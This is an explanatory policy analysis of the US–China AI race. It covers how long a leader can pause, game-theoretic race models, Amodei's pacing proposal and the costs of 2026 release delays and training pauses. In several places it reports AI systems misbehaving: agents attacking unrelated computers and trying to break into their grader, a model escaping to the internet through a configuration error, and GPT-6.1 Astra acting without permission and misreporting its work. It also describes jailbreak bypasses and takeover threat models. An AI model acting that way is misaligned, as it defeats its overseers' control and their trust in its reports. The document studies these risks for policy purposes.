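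Evidence from China is more directly relevant, but mixed. Since 2023, China has required security assessments before generative AI is released to the public. Abiri reports that the process delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, but that most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. A six-month delay would use up most or all of the American lead, but a delay of a few weeks would use up little of it.

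Not all rules slow AI developers materially. Publishing a document, as the disclosure laws of some American states require, takes far less time than obtaining a licence before each release. A badly run licensing system could slow developers materially, and small companies would probably suffer most, as small banks did under the American financial rules of 2010.

### Does being first add more security than haste removes?

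This assumption matters most to the argument and has the least evidence. Abiri argues that deregulation would first let AI-driven hacking and disinformation spread, then make biological weapons easier to build, and finally push countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

The trade-off can be put as simple arithmetic. Deploying a month early is worthwhile if

benefit of the extra month > added chance of a disaster × cost of the disaster.

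If deploying a month sooner were worth $1 billion to the country and a disaster would cost $100 billion, doing so would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point. Nobody has measured these quantities. Hegseth asserts that the benefit of speed outweighs the added risk, and Abiri asserts the opposite.

The case for deploying fast is probably stronger for some uses than for others. If a model drafts a bad supply report, an officer can correct it, so the armed forces can learn from such mistakes with little harm. A model that attacks the wrong network may do damage that nobody can reverse. This risk is more than theoretical, since AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The argument about learning from users is limited in the same way, because public use is an efficient way to find faults that produce wrong answers,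 but not faults that help someone make a weapon.

### The reply from those who favour speed

Supporters of fast deployment see the short lead as a reason to hurry. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it showed how competitive the race would be. He said President Biden's safety order, which Trump had just repealed, had hobbled American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own, which he said it obviously would not. He was wrong about China, which already had binding rules. But his wider point still holds, because those rules mainly protect political control, and Beijing loosened them before they took effect, partly to help its developers.

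OpenAI and Google make a narrower argument about regulation. In submissions to the government in 2025, OpenAI warned that a patchwork of AI regulations would slow innovation, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would save money if the government agreed, but complying with dozens of different laws can be expensive even if each is reasonable, and none of Abiri's examples of successful regulation addresses this problem. A single federal standard would solve it while preserving oversight.

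Supporters of fast deployment answer security concerns by arguing that one country's caution does not keep a capability out of the world. The U.S. federal government expects adversaries to soon have models as dangerous as American frontier models. If that is right, holding back an American model delays the danger by a few months at most, while early access gives defenders time to repair their systems. This is the best argument for speed, but it mainly supports giving new models quickly to the people who protect networks and hospitals. It is a much weaker argument for releasing them as quickly to everyone else, or for waiving the tests that commanders would use to learn when a model fails.

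## How long can a leader slow down without losing its lead?

If the leader stops work and the follower carries on at full speed, the lead shrinks by a month every month. It shrinks more slowly if the follower slows down too:

lead left = lead at the start − (length of pause × follower's speed).

Suppose the United States leads China by eight months and all American companies pause for six. If Chinese developers continue at the normal American pace, a speed of 1, the lead shrinks to 8 − 6 × 1 = 2 months. If they move at half that speed because they depend on copying American models, it shrinks to 8 − 6 × 0.5 = 5 months.

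| Follower's speed | Lead left after a six-month pause | Pause that uses up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 3.5 months | 10.7 months |
| Half | 5 months | 16 months |
| One quarter | 6.5 months | 32 months |

The best tests support a lead of at most eight months. With a six-month lead, a six-month pause would leave the leader with no lead if the follower kept advancing at full speed, and with three months if the follower advanced at half speed.

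The leader here is the United States, except in the formal models below, where it is a company or a research team. American companies could also slow down without stopping. If they worked at half speed and Chinese developers stayed at full speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. If both sides worked at half speed, the lead would not shrink.

### Copying and chips

Half speed is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models. Distillation may also protect the leader less than the table suggests. On the first day of a pause, Chinese developers would still have eight months' worth of newer American models to copy, so they could keep going at nearly full speed until they had closed most of the gap. If they ran at full speed for six months and at half speed after that, a six-month pause would still cut the lead to two months, and it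 would take four more months of pausing for the rest to disappear.

A follower that depends on copying will therefore find it hard to overtake the leader, but may have little trouble catching up. To slow the follower from the start, the leader has to block the copying. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei repeats Anthropic's calls for chip controls and curbs on distillation, and asks for better protection against model theft.

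Chip controls work slowly because the chips already in Chinese data centres keep running. New limits on sales would probably have little effect during a pause of a few months, but much more during a two-year pause. Rented computing power can change faster, since a developer can rent more within days. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind." Bessent serves in the government that runs the controls, so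 he has a reason to say they work.

Qian finds little else that could speed China up during an American slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Leading Chinese laboratories are also short of people. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and salaries at Chinese laboratories are about an eighth of American ones. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

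Given these figures, Chinese developers would be unlikely to accelerate suddenly. The figures are weaker evidence that those developers would slow down, because they all come from a period when American companies were working at full speed. A long pause could also change the figures on staff, if researchers who wanted to work at the frontier began to look for that work elsewhere.

### How much safety can a lead buy?

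A leader can use its lead to work more slowly and carefully instead of pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), later published in *AI & Society*, presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

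Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its two options are worth

undercut the leader: almost *s* − Δ

let the leader win: *s* × (1 − *e*).

The follower holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to

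*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or 1 if Δ ÷ *e* is greater than 1,

without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. At that level the follower gets 0.2 from undercutting and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, so it has nothing to gain by cutting corners. But a safety level of 0.4 still means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

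Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the safety level to 0.8, and so would halving the enmity to 0.25. Policies that widen the lead by holding a rival back may also raise enmity. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level would stay at 0.4.

More teams usually raise the chance of disaster. With full information, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

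They were surprised to find that information can raise the risk. The formulas in their paper give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5:

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 25% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 52% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because each has to choose one moderate safety level for all cases. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low, as in the middle column, but it is slightly more dangerous at an enmity of 1.

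Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications in their model. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot adjust it after seeing what the others do, all teams feel the same enmity, and everyone knows exactly how risky each project is. The model also does not let the follower copy the leader, and a lead of 0.2 has no equivalent in months, so Washington cannot use the formula to work out how long it can pause. The model is mainly useful for showing that a given lead allows more safety when the teams feel less enmity.

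### Would the other side race anyway?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the belief that a country should hurry towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They set out that belief as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does:

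| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 for you, 3 for the rival | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 2 for you, 2 for the rival |

Each side gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2, though both could have had 3 by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these payoffs leave out the harm a race may do to the winner. They list five routes to catastrophe: AI that escapes control, a group that uses obedient AI to seize power, a preventive war, a chain of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. A reader who rejects one of these still has reason to worry about the others.

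Suppose the added danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, because mutual restraint is worth 3. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. The game is now one of trust, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. They think this certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its rival through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. In later work with Rendall, they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but a government can hide or change its intentions. The argument also depends on how likely the five catastrophes are, which a list of routes doesn't show. Someone could accept the whole list and still want to race if they think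 the danger only lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.5.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

In the two models so far, each side chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like and respond to each other. A firm's speed runs from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. Once either does, a disaster may happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

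A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In the simplest case, the risk jumps to a constant rate λ once a firm passes the safety line. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at *g*(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and λ to the risk of losing everything. This gives three outcomes:

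| Risk λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but no longer constant racing |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls between them. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it raced too, and 0.3396 if it slowed until the rival caught up. This 1.5 percent difference is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would do better if both held back.

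When pacing does work in this model, the leader loses its lead because it waits on the safety line while the follower races to catch up, and then the two advance together. A company might accept this if it feared a disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but an American government that wants to stay ahead would find this outcome hard to accept. In the model, a pause also does not remove danger at once, because AI systems already ahead of safety knowledge remain dangerous until that knowledge catches up.

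Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a delay *L*. A cheating firm can then race unseen for that long and gain

hidden lead = (1 − *g*) × *L*.

If *g* is one half and the rival takes six months to detect cheating, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. The rival can then start racing, but the cheat has already made that gain. A longer delay makes the gain larger. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain pacing at all. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is shorter than some critical length. Above the upper limit of that range, they can sustain it however long the delay.

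An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on models before anyone deploys them. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms hold back because a rival would notice cheating and respond. Real companies and governments can also respond, so the newer model is more realistic on this point. It is less realistic in assuming that everyone knows where the safety line is. Two firms that disagreed about the line could each think the other was cheating.

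### Amodei's proposal

Pacing had supporters inside the industry before it became a public dispute. Fudenberg and Koh report that in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. This was a more modest request than a call for an immediate slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, METR's investigation found that agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of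 themselves for the group, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei warned that somewhat more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safeguards and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
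3. Democratic governments seek agreements with China, at four levels that range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

These steps fit the formal models fairly well. Evaluators would shorten the delay before rivals learn of new capabilities. Coordination would let a company slow down without losing its place to an American rival.

Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so a pause would delay their work too. Amodei answers that researchers still have an almost endless amount to learn from current models. Both sides could be right about different problems. Researchers can learn a good deal from today's models about how training goes wrong,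 but they may not find out how a much stronger model behaves until one exists.

A complete pause of one year would use up an eight-month lead over China unless Chinese developers worked at less than two-thirds of full speed. For a two-year pause, they would have to work at less than a third. A pause of either length therefore requires a larger lead or an agreement with Beijing.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition as it prepared to go public. A shared speed limit would tend to protect whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect. Embedded evaluators would be less convenient for Anthropic, because they could report its failures too.

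The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within two days, but President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and an account of what Anthropic had done voluntarily. It argues that people can change the size of the risk through how they build AI.

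### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei's proposal asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China at the same time. The New Indian Express considers this tension unresolved, and cites a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's scenarios, the leader would like to pause but the follower would use the pause to sprint. The way out is for the follower to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not change its mind. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

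Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would make the country more comfortable with pacing, but she concludes that the implicit target is "the larger, the better." Fear of losing to China then becomes an argument against any slowdown, regardless of test results.

The missing figure is the lead that the country wants to have left afterwards:

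longest pause = (lead − reserve) ÷ follower's speed.

An eight-month lead would let the United States pause for four months and keep four in reserve if China continued at full speed. If China slowed to half speed, the pause could last eight months. If Washington wanted to keep all eight months of its lead, it could not pause unless China also stopped. The same would be true of a 24-month lead if Washington wanted to keep all 24 months. In Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, which would allow a pause of one to two years if China continued at full speed but would leave nothing in reserve.

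Qian is right that better measurements cannot settle how large the reserve should be, because that depends on what a government fears would happen without it. But she understates how hard it is for a government to see the follower closing in, which it must do to change its mind about a pause. The published tests cover models that are already available, so if a Chinese laboratory kept a better model to itself, Washington might learn of it months late. A cautious government would therefore add the likely delay to its reserve.

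A treaty could reduce the need for a reserve, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Amodei's model for a limit on how fast AI improves itself is SALT, the American and Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

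### The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but so far more about accidents and weapons than about speed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

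At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. If an American company's agents accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model and a market crash could both qualify.

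Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because he spoke of "any military decisions" but also of AI not being autonomous in "major military actions". An agreement covering all military decisions might apply to a drone that finishes its attack alone after a pilot has chosen the target, but one limited to major actions probably would not.

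The main evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The Czech site Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes Xi's general call for human control but no specific limits on military systems. Bessent led the American side of the AI dialogue, so he had a reason to present the result as an achievement. He may still have described a real understanding, since Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

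Even a written promise would need to define human control. A human would be involved whether a commander confirmed each strike or approved a whole operation and let the software choose hundreds of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because an inspector could learn from a captured drone what its software could do, but not who had approved its last attack.

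Neither country agreed to slow the development of frontier models. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Before the summit, he had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful even without a limit on speed, because governments that measured danger in the same way could more easily agree on when to stop. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, which suggests that a shrinking lead could make agreement harder just as it became more urgent.

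The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

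## What have delayed and restricted releases cost?

No treaty limited AI development in 2026, but American companies held back models or interrupted training several times, and the US government once forced a company to withdraw two models. Most of these interruptions lasted days or weeks, so they are evidence only about the setbacks that short pauses cause. "Leader" here means a company when the setback is a lost sale or a late model, and the United States when the setback is a smaller lead over China.

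| Start, 2026 | What stopped or narrowed | Trigger | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Access to Claude Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability | Open-ended | Selected users only; newer models followed on 9 June |
| 12 June | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government order | 19 days for Fable 5 | Fable 5 returned for everyone, Mythos 5 for some organisations |
| Late July | OpenAI's training of its newest models | A security incident | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Training resumed under tighter controls |
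| 7 August | Some of OpenAI's work on Astra | Possible critical hacking ability | 27 days until release | Release with limits |
| August | Some of Anthropic's training | Followed incidents in its own tests | Several weeks | A partial pause |
| 3 September | Astra's advanced hacking functions | Confirmed critical hacking ability | Open-ended | A small group of testers first |
| 20 September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
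| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Open-ended | OpenAI dropped the October launch |

### How a company decides to hold a model back

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the top threshold for hacking, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

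The company then tests the model. In early August, OpenAI combined test scores with expert judgement and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That doubt was enough to trigger tighter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after more tests.

The rating determines which safeguards the company needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without permission. A model can act without permission during training, so some safeguards must be in place long before release. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In tests with jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

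Once the company thinks the safeguards are good enough, it can release the model, limit it or keep working on it. OpenAI delayed Astra and then released it with limits. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the main tests and judged the result itself. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

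OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without permission and gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a different model reached the internet in September, so OpenAI had separate reasons for shelving Astra and pausing training.

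In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Competition led the company to drop that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

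Rosenbacke and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such a position, which is that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. This is a better argument against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI stopped some of its training that summer without waiting for rivals to do the same. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's new policy therefore did not end voluntary pauses, but outsiders can no longer count on one.

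### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong restrictions on hacking requests and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order to block both models for foreign nationals everywhere, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

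Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its restrictions. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says the report made the White House worry about China's access, although RANE describes the bypass as giving access to Mythos 5.

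Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If so, the order did not keep this ability from China. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so it had a reason to play down the danger. But it also says that CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested the restrictions and agreed they were extremely strong.

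On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The lost sales must have been well below a simple upper limit. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July. At that rate, the company's total sales over 19 days would be

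$65 billion × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $3.4 billion.

Anthropic kept selling its other models during the suspension, and many customers could switch to them. If the suspension cut sales by a tenth, the company lost about $340 million.

Some effects continued after the models returned. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Customers had also learned that a model they relied on could become unavailable in one evening. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process for doing so. It argues that nearly all new releases would stop if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak.

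### What the training pauses cost

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, and the company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. If that run had been on hold since 20 July, when OpenAI shut down part of its training system, it was delayed by 39 days.

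OpenAI has described the cost in two ways that seem to conflict. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Less than three weeks later, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the August restrictions on Astra had left total chip use for reinforcement learning almost unchanged.

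The explanation is that researchers found other work for the chips. In the week after 7 August, chip use on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent while use on other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that for every 100 chips working on Astra-class models beforehand, about 293 worked on others:

| Models | Chips before | Chips after |
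|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 |
| Others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Total chip use fell by only about 2 percent, but Astra's share of it fell from a quarter to about a tenth. When researchers could choose freely, they used those chips for Astra, so the replacement work was probably worth less to them. The comparison also starts on 7 August, after the July shutdown had already cut chip use sharply, so it leaves out most of the loss from the two-week pause.

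These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company benefits from appearing careful without appearing to fall behind. tbreak reported that Gina Neff, who directs a technology centre at Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release". Her doubt affects how to interpret the figures, because a pause that interrupts little important work will do little to set a company back.

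The September pause was broader, covering training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said the pause lasted 11 days.

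OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs use, so fixing it also helped people outside OpenAI.

OpenAI's pauses in July and September lasted 25 days in total. If the whole American industry had stopped for that long while China continued at full speed, a six-to-eight-month lead would have shrunk by between a tenth and a seventh. The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, because other American companies kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and the model led Artificial Analysis's index by the end of the month.

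Permanent safeguards may cost a company more than the pauses do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If that applied to all its work and chips were the only limit, the company would do

12 months ÷ 1.2 = 10 months

of work each year. That loss of two months is more than twice as long as the two pauses combined. The real figure is lower because the monitoring does not cover everything, but the cost continues for as long as the safeguard does. In return, the company finds problems sooner. In September, monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, according to Mint, though the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

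### Late releases and missing functions

A training pause delays later models, while a delayed release keeps a finished model from customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Training of the company's most capable models stopped on 20 September, so customers who received Sol and Luna that week may hardly have noticed the pause.

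OpenAI announced its concern about hacking on 7 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, so that concern cannot have delayed the model by more than 27 days. The earlier training pause may have added to the delay, but OpenAI had not announced a release date that would show by how much. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the release timing was unclear.

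A late release reduces the measured American lead, but the actual lead need not shrink if researchers can still use the model to develop the next one. OpenAI, however, also restricted Astra internally, so it lost some of the benefit of using the model for development.

A company can quickly lose the commercial value of being first. By not selling Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic gave up about three weeks of offering the better hacking tool before GPT-5.5 caught up.

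Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If every leading company has to start with restricted releases, each loses less ground to the others.

A company that restricts one function of a model can still sell the rest. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders later. The sales lost to this restriction matter to OpenAI because it sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

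Other users face interruptions. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a customer's own software runs through OpenAI's servers stops, so a business that leaves an agent working overnight may find the job unfinished.

Safeguards also impose burdens that a comparison of release dates doesn't capture. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its restrictions. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it admits is a real disadvantage with customers.

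OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model and gave up the sales. It may still use what it learned in a later model. Customers lost access to the model, but they also avoided some extra work, because they would have had to spend more time checking a model that misreports its own work.

### Before and after

American companies did not visibly lose ground to China in the months after the first pauses. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, which Chan and Castillo attribute to new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Chinese companies also kept releasing models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August. However, the fall in Kimi K3's rank does not measure the gap, because six slightly better models would lower it as much as six far better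 ones. The September ranking also came before OpenAI's second pause.

The highest model score kept rising at about the usual rate. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of 14.

This comparison is too imprecise to detect a short delay. With progress at 14 points a year, a one-month delay from the pauses would have lowered the American frontier's index score by only 1.2 points, which is well within the uncertainty around a single model's score.

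Revenue figures are also imprecise. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion. The two reports may measure different things, since a rise of up to 75 percent in about seven weeks would be extraordinary. Sales do not appear to have collapsed, but these figures are not enough to estimate how much more OpenAI would have sold if it had released Astra earlier.

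A before-and-after comparison could mislead even with perfect data. Companies tend to pause when a model has just become much more capable, so pauses coincide with rapid progress and seem to set companies back less than they do. OpenAI held up its largest run for future versions of Astra, so any loss would show up in later models, not in the September rankings. Companies were also adding chips and using AI for more of their research, which could hide the effect of a few lost weeks.

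Restrictions may also slow China by limiting distillation, so China could share part of an American delay. Rankings cannot separate this effect from everything else that changed that summer.

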